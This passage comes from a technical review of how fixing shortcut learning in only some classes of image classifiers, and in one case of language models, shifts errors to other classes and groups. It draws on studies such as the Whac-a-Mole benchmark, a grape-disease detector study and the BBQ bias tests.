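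This table compares the policies on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The middle column covers the 50 classes that strong cropping damaged most, which may differ from the classes step 3 selects.

| Cropping policy | All 1,000 classes | 50 worst-affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (8%) | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild for every class (60%) | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
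| None for the damaged classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted for 10 attracting classes | 76.70% | 54.99% | 77.84% |
| Adjusted for 30 attracting classes | 76.70% | 55.48% | 77.82% |
| Adjusted for 50 attracting classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Adjusting 50 classes recovered almost half of what mild cropping recovers, and it lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points instead of 2.1. Adjusting the first ten classes produced 44% of that gain. With ViT-S, a small vision transformer, adjusting ten classes raised accuracy on the damaged classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

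The correction still caused more errors than it fixed. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so a gain of 2.4 points on the 50 damaged classes means about 60 more photographs were classified correctly, while a loss of 0.24 points on the other 950 classes means about 114 fewer were. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the damaged classes matter to the developer.

The gains may also be slightly overstated, because the study used the same validation photographs to choose the classes and cropping strengths and to measure the result. It reports no control in which the same number of random classes received milder cropping. The failed remedy is a partial substitute, since weakening the cropping for the wrong classes did not help.

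The rule takes a lot of compute because it needs a trained network for every strength it considers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ten networks at each of ten strengths, and estimate that the whole study took roughly 5,000 GPU hours, mostly for these runs. A developer could train one network per strength, but would still need ten full training runs before the final one. In the previous section's model, all ten count toward D, the compute used to rank the classes. Two networks, one trained with strong cropping and one with milder cropping, are enough to see which classes attract more errors, but not to find the best strength for each.

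Fine-tuning a finished network could not replace the final run. Five more epochs with either the adjusted or the ordinary policy lowered accuracy on the damaged classes from 53.9% to 53.4%. The researchers suspect that the network had already memorised the training photographs.

### Losses that come from the labels

Some of the apparent damage came from ImageNet's labeling, which gives each photograph one label even though many photographs show several objects or fit more than one class. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements with ReaL, a set of improved annotations for the validation photographs. People checked candidate labels generated by large vision models, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any label that fits.

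By this measure, strong cropping lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes by about 1 point on average instead of 5. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. Accuracy on "barn spider" had fallen from 63% to 47% with the original labels, but with ReaL it was highest under the strongest cropping.

They also categorized the confusions that strong cropping made more common in the most affected classes, excluding animal classes because their labels are less reliable.

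| Type of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar kinds of object | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Classes with nearly the same meaning | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

This helps explain why Bouchacourt and colleagues found no pattern. "Frying pan" and "bath towel" have little in common, but most of the damaged classes are easily confused with a similar class. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" need no correction, because either label is right. A developer who ranks classes by accuracy could easily spend effort on such a pair, so it is worth checking the labels of the least accurate classes before correcting them.

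Adjusting the attracting classes still helped with the better labels, but by less. For the 50 classes with the largest ReaL losses, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 72.0% with ten classes adjusted and to 72.3% with 30. Adjusting 50 classes gave 72.2%, so most of the gain came from the first ten. Average accuracy again fell by about 0.1 points.

### Giving more weight to the worst class

Another option is to leave the images alone and make errors on the worst class count for more. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024) show in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* that when all the weight is on the worst class, the network gets worse on the others until one of them becomes the worst. The weight then moves to that class, and training oscillates instead of settling.

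Their method, CLAM, prevents this by keeping the weight of every class above a minimum. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy in the worst tenth of the classes from 53.6% to 56.4%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 35.9% to 36.7%, well within the variation between cropping strengths. Jiang and colleagues also argue that uneven accuracy between classes is a general problem that augmentation can worsen, so it would remain even if developers stopped cropping.

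Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, take the weight for a class from the classes most similar to it. They studied adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where "cat" is the hardest class and the network mostly mistakes cats for similar animals such as dogs. They also trained networks on only five classes, using the same photographs of cats each time. "Cat" was the easiest class when the other four were non-animals and the hardest when they were animals.

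For each pair of classes, DAFA moves weight from the easier class to the harder one. The amount depends on how much probability the network gives the easier class on images of the harder one. In a simplified version of the rule, if the network gives "dog" an average probability of 0.2 on images of cats, the weight of "cat" rises from 1 to 1.2 and the weight of "dog" falls from 1 to 0.8. A dissimilar class such as "truck" would lose almost no weight.

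DAFA raised accuracy on the worst class under attack from 21.3% to 30.5%, while the average fell only from 49.8% to 49.1%. An earlier method that restrains classes according to their accuracy, without regard to similarity, reached 25.8% on the worst class and lowered the average to 44.7%. This supports treating the rival classes, but DAFA also strengthens the class with the errors, so the result does not separate the two effects.

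Treating both classes in a confused pair can still fail. A table of confusions shows which classes the network mixes up, but not what change would separate them. In *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*, Nouri (2026) trained a trial network on handwritten letters, found the eight pairs it confused most, and added a penalty that pushes the two letters of each pair apart. Confusions between I and L fell from 344 to 334, but those between G and Q rose from 137 to 145. Over the whole test set of 20,800 letters, the penalty corrected 124 errors and introduced 116 new ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

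### From cropping to shortcuts

These experiments change how strongly the network trains on certain classes, or which parts of the photographs it is given. None of them removes a known shortcut. The link to shortcuts is closest for objects that often appear together. For example, a crop from a photograph of an academic gown may show only the mortarboard, and training on it with the label "academic gown" teaches the network to rely on the hat.

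Real shortcuts also cause this kind of competition. Neuhaus and colleagues found fountains misclassified as "fireboat" because of their jets of water. These errors lower the accuracy of "fountain", but SpuFix corrects the score of "fireboat", the class wrongly predicted. More training on fountains might help too, but it would not stop other scenes with jets of water from being labelled "fireboat".

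A model can also assign a class to images that belong to none of the listed classes, as when it labels images of bird feeders "hummingbird". Neither count includes these errors unless the test set contains such images.

### A class that attracts unfamiliar images

In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, Wang (2026) tested several ways of dealing with such a class. The study used an object detector, which draws a box around each sign of disease and names the disease. The 3,288 training, validation and test images cover six grape diseases. For five of them, annotators drew boxes around individual patches of damage, but for mosaic virus most boxes enclosed a whole leaf. The typical mosaic box covered 43% of the image, compared with 8% or less for the other diseases.

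On ordinary test images, mosaic virus scored highest of the six classes. Wang then ran the detector on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato plants, so any detection of a grape disease was false. The detector produced 12,221 detections, 65.7% of them mosaic virus, although that class had only 4.9% of the boxes in the dataset.

Wang retrained the detector with four different changes to the data. These comparisons use a faster, lower-resolution way of loading the photographs, which is why the unchanged detector has fewer false detections here.

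| Change to the training data | False "mosaic virus" | False detections of other diseases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,379 | 3,797 | 9,176 |
| Remove mosaic virus | 0 | 7,056 | 7,056 |
| Shrink mosaic boxes to a quarter of their area | 1,805 | 4,166 | 5,971 |
| Shrink botrytis boxes to a quarter of their area | about 2,985 | about 971 | 3,956 |
| Enlarge black rot boxes to cover whole leaves | 3,718 | 3,714 | 7,432 |

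Removing the mosaic virus class eliminated its 5,379 false detections, but the other classes gained 3,259. False detections of botrytis, a grey mould, rose by 51%, from 3,537 to 5,350. Those of downy mildew rose by almost 470%, from 215 to 1,225. Removing the class also removed about a tenth of the training images, which may have contributed to the increase.

Shrinking the mosaic boxes worked better overall and kept the class. It reduced false detections of mosaic virus by 66%, while those of the other diseases rose by only about 10%. The class lost its unusually high score on ordinary grape images, though part of that loss may be because smaller boxes are harder to place.

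The best result came from shrinking the boxes of botrytis, the class with the second most false detections. This lowered total false detections by 57% and those of mosaic virus by 44%, although Wang had not changed the mosaic virus boxes. The class with the most errors is therefore not always the best one to treat. Wang recommends correcting all classes with overly large boxes at the same time.

Large boxes do not explain why the detector reported mosaic virus on these images in the first place. After Wang enlarged the black rot boxes until they resembled the mosaic boxes in size and number, the detector reported black rot on none of the 5,156 photographs. The detector may assign unfamiliar images to the class whose training photographs they resemble most, but this is untested.

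The study is also limited to one dataset and one training run per change. The detector hardly ever confused one grape disease with another (4 of 1,242 cases), so the classes competed as labels for unfamiliar images rather than for each other's images. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a detector can also report nothing, which would have been correct for all of these photographs.

### Ranking by both kinds of error

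The three dependence scores described earlier use only images that contain the class being scored. They can show that a class depends on a shortcut, but not how many images of other classes the model wrongly assigns to it. A ranking should therefore include these errors as well as the model's errors on images of the class itself.

Similar classes and doubtful labels also produce false positives, so a raw count of them is not enough to identify a class that depends on a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting only the increase in false positives over milder cropping. To test for a shortcut, a developer could compare the model's predictions on images with and without it. If the model predicts "fireboat" for 30% of fountains that have a jet of water but only 2% of those that don't (invented figures), the jet is a likely cause, and "fireboat" should move up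 the ranking. *UNMASK* makes a similar comparison for suspicious words in text.

In the invented example at the start of this section, "wheel" suffers the most errors, 30, and "car" attracts the most, 29. Adding errors suffered and attracted gives 33 for "wheel" and 32 for "car", so the sum alone would not settle which class to treat. The pair count is more useful because it shows that 28 of the errors are wheels labelled "car". That makes "car" the better place to start, and a trial correction of each class would show whether the guess is right.

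The test also needs images that belong to none of the classes, such as plants other than grapes or bird feeders without birds. On the ordinary grape test images, the detector produced 16 false detections of mosaic virus, fewer than for any other disease.

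## What removing only some shortcuts does to errors

A photograph often contains several shortcuts, so removing only one can increase the errors caused by the others. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) named this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game. Selective mitigation risks the same effect, because correcting only some classes usually leaves some shortcuts in place.

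### Cars with two shortcuts

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a set of composite images with a car in the centre, a background behind it and another object on the right. The classifier must tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. Alleys and stop signs count as urban, while forest roads and cows count as country. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

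Li and colleagues then tested several corrections with labels for only one of the two shortcuts, a common situation in practice. The table shows accuracy in per cent, calculated from the gaps they report. The first results column weights the groups as in the training set.

| Correction | Shortcut labels used | Like the training set | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
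|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| DFR | Background | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4 | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |
| DFR | Both | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |

Whenever a method had labels for only one shortcut, its accuracy fell in the group where only the other shortcut was mismatched. For example, GroupDRO with background labels gained 9.5 points on cars with the wrong background but lost 17.3 points on cars with the wrong object. The largest loss came from a method that discards training images until all groups are the same size. With only object labels, its accuracy on cars with the wrong background was 32.9%.

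Accuracy on cars with both shortcuts mismatched rose in all of these cases. These cars are normally the group with the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy can improve even when accuracy on another group falls sharply. Li and colleagues therefore report accuracy for each group separately.

Methods such as JTT, which infer the shortcut from a network's early mistakes, have the same problem. After one epoch of standard training, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were close to 71%. The mistakes JTT collects therefore depend on when its first model stops training. With one epoch, JTT raised accuracy on cars with the wrong background to 87.8% but lowered it to 82.6% on cars with the wrong object. With two epochs, the figures were 71.3% and 89.3%, so JTT instead harmed accuracy on cars with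 the wrong background. Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and also found that JTT reduced errors from the background and increased those from the object.

### A watermark in one class

The other test set, ImageNet-W, is based on a shortcut that Li and colleagues discovered in ImageNet's carton class. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the validation photographs do. Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W by adding a similar transparent watermark to every image in the ImageNet validation set.

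The overall accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on "carton" rose by 40 points. Across all the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points over the whole set, so something else, such as the watermark hiding part of the object, probably caused much of its lost accuracy. Models trained on far more data were less affected. Versions of CLIP, for example, lost between 3.6 and 4.9 points overall and gained 12 to 16 on "carton".

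Corrections for other ImageNet shortcuts sometimes made the watermark problem worse. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on photographs with altered textures. This reduced the network's dependence on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on "carton" by 36 points instead of 30. Altering backgrounds gave the same increase. This evidence is much weaker than the UrbanCars results, because a six-point difference on one class amounts to only three photographs.

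They suggest that alterations can work against each other. Changing the texture of a photograph, for instance, can make the watermark stand out more. Their own correction, Last Layer Ensemble, keeps the alterations apart:

1. Choose an alteration for each known kind of shortcut, such as swapping the background.
2. Train a separate last layer on the images with each alteration, and one more on the unaltered images. All of them use the same earlier layers.
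3. Train another layer to recognise which alteration an image resembles.
4. At test time, combine the predictions of the last layers, giving more weight to those that suit the image.

On UrbanCars, accuracy was 96.7% on images like the training set and at most 5.9 points lower in the other groups. On ImageNet, the accuracy lost to the watermark fell from 25.4 points to 6.2, and the network also depended less on texture and background. Without step 4, when Li and colleagues averaged the last layers equally, the watermark still lowered accuracy by 17.8 points. The method needs no shortcut labels for individual images, but the developer must know every kind of shortcut in advance, so it doesn't make it safe to correct only some of them.

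### When a group is classified correctly

Li and colleagues called for a theory of the Whac-a-Mole effect, and Alavi later developed one. It describes a linear classifier with two equally common classes. Every example has a core feature and several shortcuts, each of which points to one of the classes. In the training data, each feature points to the right class more than half the time, and the features are independent within each class. A correction removes a shortcut by editing the training examples so that the shortcut points to a random class.

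Given enough data, logistic regression adds up the evidence from the features. If a feature points to the right class with probability q, its strength is

s = ln(q / (1 − q))

A shortcut that is right 95% of the time has a strength of 2.94, and one that is right 90% of the time has 2.20. Editing a shortcut at random makes q equal to 0.5, so its strength is ln 1, or zero, and it drops out of the sum. The classifier's margin in a group is then

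M = core strength + remaining shortcuts that agree with the label − remaining shortcuts that disagree

When the core feature points to the right class, the classifier gets the group right if and only if M is greater than zero. Alavi proves that this rule also holds for noise-free data, in which the core feature and the remaining shortcuts always match the label during training. A feature's strength then depends on its size instead of its reliability.

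The worst group is the one in which every remaining shortcut disagrees with the label. Its margin is the core strength minus the sum of the remaining shortcuts' strengths, so removing a shortcut of strength s raises the margin by s. Removing more shortcuts therefore never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it may stay at zero until the margin becomes positive.

Removing a shortcut can increase errors in other groups, because it lowers the margin by s in any group where the shortcut agrees with the label. Predictions for such a group change from right to wrong exactly when its margin was positive but no larger than s. In those cases, the shortcut had been helping the core feature outweigh another shortcut that disagreed with the label.

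The classifier gets every group right once the core is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. A developer can reach this point with the fewest removals by removing the strongest shortcuts first, because this minimizes the combined strength of the shortcuts left after each removal.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the core has a strength of 2.0 and three shortcuts have strengths of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.3. The shortcuts add up to 2.8, so the worst group has a margin of −0.8. Removing the strongest shortcut leaves 1.3 and raises the worst margin to 0.7, so the classifier gets every group right while still using two shortcuts. Removing only the shortcut of strength 1.0 would also be enough, though the margin would be just 0.2. That might be the better choice if that shortcut were much easier to edit. Removing only the weakest would leave the worst group misclassified, with a margin of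 −0.5.

Suppose the core has a strength of 0.8 and two shortcuts have strengths of 1.5 and 1.0. The table gives each group's margin.

| Shortcuts that disagree with the label | Nothing removed | 1.5 removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Only 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Only 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both | −1.7 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Removing the stronger shortcut raises the worst group's margin from −1.7 to −0.2, but the classifier still gets that group wrong. The margin for the group in which only the weaker shortcut disagrees falls from 1.3 to −0.2, so the classifier now gets two groups wrong instead of one.

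This can raise the error rate even though the worst margin has improved. Shortcuts with strengths of 1.5 and 1.0 are right about 82% and 73% of the time. The newly misclassified group would then make up 22% of the training examples with a correct core feature, and the group that was already misclassified would make up 5%. On new data with the same proportions, the error rate for such examples would rise from 5% to 27%. Removing both shortcuts would reduce it to zero.

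### Tests with four and eight shortcuts

Alavi first checked the rule in simulations, where it matched the fitted classifier in all but 0.39% of 7,680 cases. Nearly all the exceptions were close to ties. But when Alavi edited only half of the training examples, the classifier kept some of its dependence on the edited shortcuts, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

The proof does not apply to deep networks, so Alavi also trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained the network five times for each combination of shortcuts removed.

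With standard training, accuracy was 99.2% on images like the training set and 0% in the worst group. Removing all four shortcuts raised the worst group to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that the network could reach from the animal alone. But accuracy on images like the training set fell to 73.0%, because the shortcuts had been much more reliable there than the network was at recognising the animals.

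When Alavi removed some of the shortcuts, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy were in the predicted direction. Accuracy dropped by an average of 32.7 points when the removed shortcut agreed with the label and a remaining one disagreed.

One of the rule's predictions failed. Removing another shortcut should make no difference to a group once all the shortcuts that disagree with the label are gone, but these groups lost 8.5 points, mostly when the last shortcut was removed. In some of the pictures, the network misidentified the animal, and a shortcut that agreed with the label had been compensating for the error. The rule doesn't cover these pictures because it assumes the network identifies the core feature, the animal, correctly.

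Alavi then added four more shortcuts, all small marks, and removed only the original four. In the groups where only the new shortcuts disagreed with the label, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Where only the original shortcuts disagreed, it rose from 98.0% to 100%. Worst-group accuracy was 0% before and after, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the drop.

A simple count gives nearly the same result. The network hardly used the animal, and the four remaining shortcuts were about equally strong. There are 15 ways in which at least one of the four can disagree with the label:

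- One disagrees (4 groups). The other three outweigh it, so the network should get all four groups right.
- Two disagree (6 groups). The stronger pair decides, so the network should get half of these groups right.
- Three or four disagree (5 groups). The network should get all of these wrong.

That makes 7 groups out of 15, or 46.7%.

### Photographs with two shortcuts

The losses were much smaller on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts. The background matched the class 95% of the time, and a watermark that Alavi added matched it 90% of the time. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

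| Shortcuts removed | Worst-group accuracy | Loss in another group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | – |
| Background | 93.4% | Only the watermark disagrees: 97.3% → 93.5% |
| Watermark | 85.8% | Only the background disagrees: 91.9% → 86.2% |
| Both | 98.2% | – |

Removing only the background, the stronger shortcut, raised the worst group by about 27 points, and removing only the other shortcut raised it by about 19, but both corrections harmed a group. The bird network could probably do without a shortcut because it already recognised birds well, whereas the CIFAR network had learned to recognise cats and dogs from only 8,000 small pictures.

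Better pretraining did not remove the problem when Alavi repeated the experiment with six networks of different sizes. With standard training, worst-group accuracy ranged from 54.7% for a ResNet-18 to 85.4% for the largest version of CLIP. Removing both shortcuts raised it to at least 97.1% for all six.

### Shortcuts that hide each other

A developer has to find a shortcut before removing it. One way to test a suspected shortcut is to edit it in many images and count how often the prediction changes, but this can fail when several shortcuts support the same answer.

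Alavi gives an example with noise-free data, a core feature of strength 1.0 and two shortcuts of strength 0.8 each. In an ordinary image all three agree, so the margin is 2.6. Reversing one shortcut subtracts 0.8 instead of adding it, which lowers the margin to 1.0 and leaves the prediction unchanged. The test therefore detects no dependence on either shortcut. Yet when both shortcuts disagree with the label, the margin is −0.6 and the classifier is wrong.

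This happened in the experiment with eight shortcuts, where no single edit changed more than 1.3% of the predictions and the test detected no shortcuts in three of five runs. Alavi's method instead measures how far an edit moves the classifier's raw score and compares this with the effect of harmless edits such as mirroring the image. In the example above, reversing either shortcut moves the score by 1.6, so the dependence is visible even though the prediction stays the same. The method found all eight shortcuts in every run.

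Dependence scores for classes could have the same weakness. The spurious gap counts correct predictions, so a class with two shortcuts that usually appear together may look safe when only one is missing. The co-occurrence ratio is better because it uses probabilities, but these barely change when a network is very confident. If removing the companion lowers a raw score from 10 to 7, the probability in a yes-or-no classifier falls only from 99.995% to 99.91%, so the ratio stays almost exactly 1.

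A developer who ranks classes only once, before any correction, could miss a shortcut that becomes detectable only after another is removed. In one run on the two-shortcut Waterbirds dataset, a version of Alavi's method that finds candidate shortcuts from the network's mistakes detected the watermark only after removing the background shortcut.

### Edits that damage the object

Editing thousands of images by hand is impractical, so developers often generate the edits automatically and use another model to check them. Some edits will damage the object. If the checker accepts a picture in which a landbird has replaced the waterbird but the label is still "waterbird", the network learns to rely less on the bird when predicting the label.

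Damaging the picture does more harm when some shortcuts remain. Those shortcuts still agree with the label, so they become more reliable relative to the bird. If no shortcut remains, the network has no alternative to the bird.

In Alavi's model, a share δ of damaged edits lowers the reliability of the core feature from q to q(1 − δ) + (1 − q)δ. The worst group stays correct as long as this is higher than r, the reliability of a single shortcut as strong as all the remaining ones together. The largest tolerable share is therefore

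δ* = (q − r) / (2q − 1)

Suppose the core feature is right 99% of the time. If one shortcut that is 90% reliable remains, the limit is 0.09 / 0.98, or about 9%. If no shortcut remains, r is 0.5 and the limit is 50%.

Alavi tested this on the two-shortcut Waterbirds by replacing some of the birds with birds of the other class and keeping the labels. With only the background removed, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were bad, slightly below the 66.5% from standard training. With both shortcuts removed, it was still 85.9% when 10% of the edits were bad.

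The limits Alavi had predicted for this dataset, 10% with the watermark remaining and 50% with nothing remaining, were too high. Alavi had assumed that the classes were equally common, but only 21% of the birds were waterbirds. Adjusting the formula for this gives limits of 3% and 21%, which fit the results, though Alavi adjusted it after seeing them.

Alavi's method checks a sample of 50 accepted edits of each type and discards the type if more than 15% of the sample might be bad. Without this check, swapped birds entered the training set and worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

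In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) train networks to ignore the parts of each image that masks mark as irrelevant. Masks that were too large did the most damage because they also covered core features, while masks that were too small had little effect. They conclude that the quality of the masks matters more than their number. They also name the Whac-a-Mole effect as a key limitation of their method, but argue that it arises mainly when developers fail to identify all the shortcuts.

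### Which shortcuts need correcting

A dataset may have dozens of labels that correlate with the class, and correcting for all of them can be wasteful. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, look for a smaller set that is enough to correct for. Their example is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors detect from photographs of the retina. A patient's sex affects the appearance of the retina, so a network can use it as a shortcut if it correlates with the disease in the training data. A high sugar intake also correlates with the disease, but if it affects the photograph only through the disease, the network has no separate sign of it to use.

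Zheng and Makar prove that it is enough to correct for the labels that affect the image directly, as long as the data follow their causal assumptions. They find these labels with two statistical tests:

1. Drop a label if it has no relationship with the class once all the other labels are known.
2. Keep a remaining label only if the image still carries information about it once the class and all the other labels are known.

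Testing millions of pixels directly is unreliable, so the method first trains a network to predict the labels from the image, then runs the test in step 2 on the network's predictions. In an experiment on Waterbirds images with 12 labels, only two labels, the background and a simulated camera fault, affected the image. The method picked exactly those two in all ten runs. When step 2 used raw images instead, the method found both in only one run.

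The correction gives each training example the weight

P(class) × P(shortcuts) / P(class and shortcuts together)

If half of the birds are waterbirds, half of the backgrounds are water, and bird and background match 75% of the time, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.125, or 2. A waterbird on water gets 0.25 / 0.375, or about 0.67. The weighted data then contain as many waterbirds on land as on water.

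Adding unnecessary labels makes these weights unstable. With two classes, two yes-or-no labels give eight combinations and 12 give 8,192, many with few or no examples. In the Waterbirds experiment, correcting for all 12 labels worked less well under changed conditions than correcting for the two that mattered.

The two theories define "sufficient" differently. Zheng and Makar leave out labels that the network cannot use separately from the object, and aim to remove all dependence on the rest. Alavi's rule lets the classifier keep using real shortcuts if the core is stronger than all of them together. Alavi's sufficient set can therefore be smaller, but choosing it requires reliable estimates of how strong the core and the shortcuts are, and a remaining shortcut can still change the prediction when the object is hard to see.

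Neither approach can identify the core feature from ordinary training data alone. Alavi proves this for one core feature and one shortcut. If "waterbird" meant a bird photographed on water, the background would be the core feature and the bird the shortcut, yet the training data could be identical. A classifier that labels every mismatched image correctly under one meaning would be wrong on all of them under the other. The developer has to supply the meaning, through edits that preserve the label or assumptions about what causes what.

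### From shortcuts to classes

Alavi's theorem is about choosing which shortcuts to remove. Extending it to the choice of which classes to correct is an inference that neither Alavi nor Zheng and Makar test.

The inference is reasonable when each class has its own shortcut, such as the watermark for "carton" or the bird feeder for "hummingbird". Treating a class then removes one shortcut, so starting with the most dependent classes resembles removing the strongest shortcuts first. The classes still compete for the same images, as the previous section described, and the two-class model covers only the simplest form of this competition.

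A class chosen for correction may have more than one shortcut. In the reproduction by Kim and colleagues, the model's recognition of skis depended almost equally on snow and on people. Correcting for snow alone could therefore increase errors on photos of skis in snow without a person, because the snow had been compensating for the missing person.

The inference fails when classes share a shortcut, because correcting one class removes only part of it. Suppose the background matches the class 95% of the time in the Waterbirds dataset, and a developer randomises it for waterbirds but not for landbirds. Half of the waterbirds are now on land, compared with 95% of the landbirds. A land background is still evidence for "landbird", with a log-likelihood ratio of ln(0.95 / 0.5), or 0.64. A water background is still evidence for "waterbird", with a log-likelihood ratio of ln(0.5 / 0.05), or 2.30.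 This table shows how much the background adds to each group's margin when the classes are equally common.

| Group | Before | After treating only waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +2.94 | +2.30 |
| Waterbird on land | −2.94 | −0.64 |
| Landbird on land | +2.94 | +0.64 |
| Landbird on water | −2.94 | −2.30 |

The treated class, waterbirds, benefits because being on land now counts against it much less. The untreated class, landbirds, loses most of the help it got from the shortcut but keeps most of the harm. For example, if the core feature has a strength of 1.4 and a watermark of strength 2.20 disagrees with the label, the margin for a landbird on land falls from 2.14 to −0.16. The model now misclassifies that image, even though the developer never edited any landbird images.

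This calculation assumes that each image gets only one label. In COCO-Stuff each class has its own yes-or-no output, so "ski" and "skateboard" can both rely on the shortcut "person" without a prediction of one ruling out the other. That may be one reason Singh and colleagues saw so little change outside their 20 treated classes. In a single-label classifier, it would be safer to remove a shared shortcut simultaneously from all the classes that use it.

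## Biases that remain in untreated classes and groups

A bias can remain after selective mitigation for three reasons. The developer may have measured the class's dependence on the shortcut and found it below the cutoff for treatment. The dependence score may have been unable to detect the shortcut. Or correcting other classes may have harmed a class that was previously sound. Treating a few more classes helps only in the first case, where the ranking already reflects the bias.

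### Forks: measured, but below the cut

"Fork" is not on the COCO-Stuff list of Singh and colleagues, where the lowest ratio is 1.76, so it must have scored no higher than that. When Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier, "fork" with "dining table" had a ratio of 1.78, enough for their top 20. This means the classifier's average confidence in a fork was 44% lower without a table than with one. But Kim and colleagues kept the original list for their corrections, so neither team treated "fork".

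"Mouse" also entered the new list, at 1.87 with "keyboard". The original list had the pair reversed, with "keyboard" as the class and "mouse" as its companion, so the correction targeted keyboards without a mouse but not mice without a keyboard.

Both teams tested their untreated classes on all test images together. Neither published a separate score for forks without a table, so readers can't tell how much the models still relied on tables to recognize forks.

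### Chest drains: a shortcut the score cannot detect

In a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that most X-rays in the pneumothorax class showed a drain. The classifier did far worse on patients without a drain than its overall result suggested. A missed diagnosis matters most for these patients, because those with a drain are already being treated.

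A co-occurrence ratio can detect this dependence on chest drains only if someone has labelled which X-rays show a drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) had these labels for the pneumothorax cases in NIH-CXR14, a public collection of chest X-rays, but not for the other patients. With such labels, a developer can count the pneumothorax cases without a drain that a model misses, but not the false alarms in patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

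In *Slicing Through Bias*, an automatic search for sets of images with unusually poor results pointed to drains as a possible shortcut. A further check supported this, as the model was more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, in both sexes and whether or not the patient had the condition. Such searches can also fail. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that many of them group images by the network's own features. Training encourages a network to ignore differences irrelevant to the label, so those features may not separate images that differ subtly in how the hospital took them.

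An undetected shortcut can make a classifier perform much worse than guessing. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, measured an AUC of 0.23 for an ordinary disease classifier on images where the shortcut suggested the wrong diagnosis. Adjusting the model's probabilities after training raised the AUC to 0.73, but the adjustment treats images with and without the shortcut differently, so the developer must already know about the shortcut.

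### Physical appearance: harmed by a correction for gender

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to avoid gender bias and then tested them on other social biases. They used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions. Half of them don't give enough information to answer, so the correct choice is an option such as "Not answerable", but a biased model picks a person instead.

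The training used 3,847 gender questions and direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in a pair. The table shows accuracy on questions about physical appearance, which the training did not include.

| Model | Text does not settle the answer | Text settles the answer | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
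| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

Before the training, Mistral was as accurate on unsettled questions about appearance as on those about gender (88.6%), so a ranking by accuracy would not have singled out appearance. Afterwards, its accuracy rose to 99.4% on gender but fell by 11 points on appearance, even though the last column showed an improvement.

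The training may have made the models more likely to name a person, which improves accuracy when the text settles the answer and reduces it when the text does not. This cannot fully explain the results, because accuracy on unsettled questions about race rose in all three models. Llama also became less accurate on unsettled questions about disability and sexual orientation. The training and test questions share a format, and all three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

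### Correcting one social bias at a time

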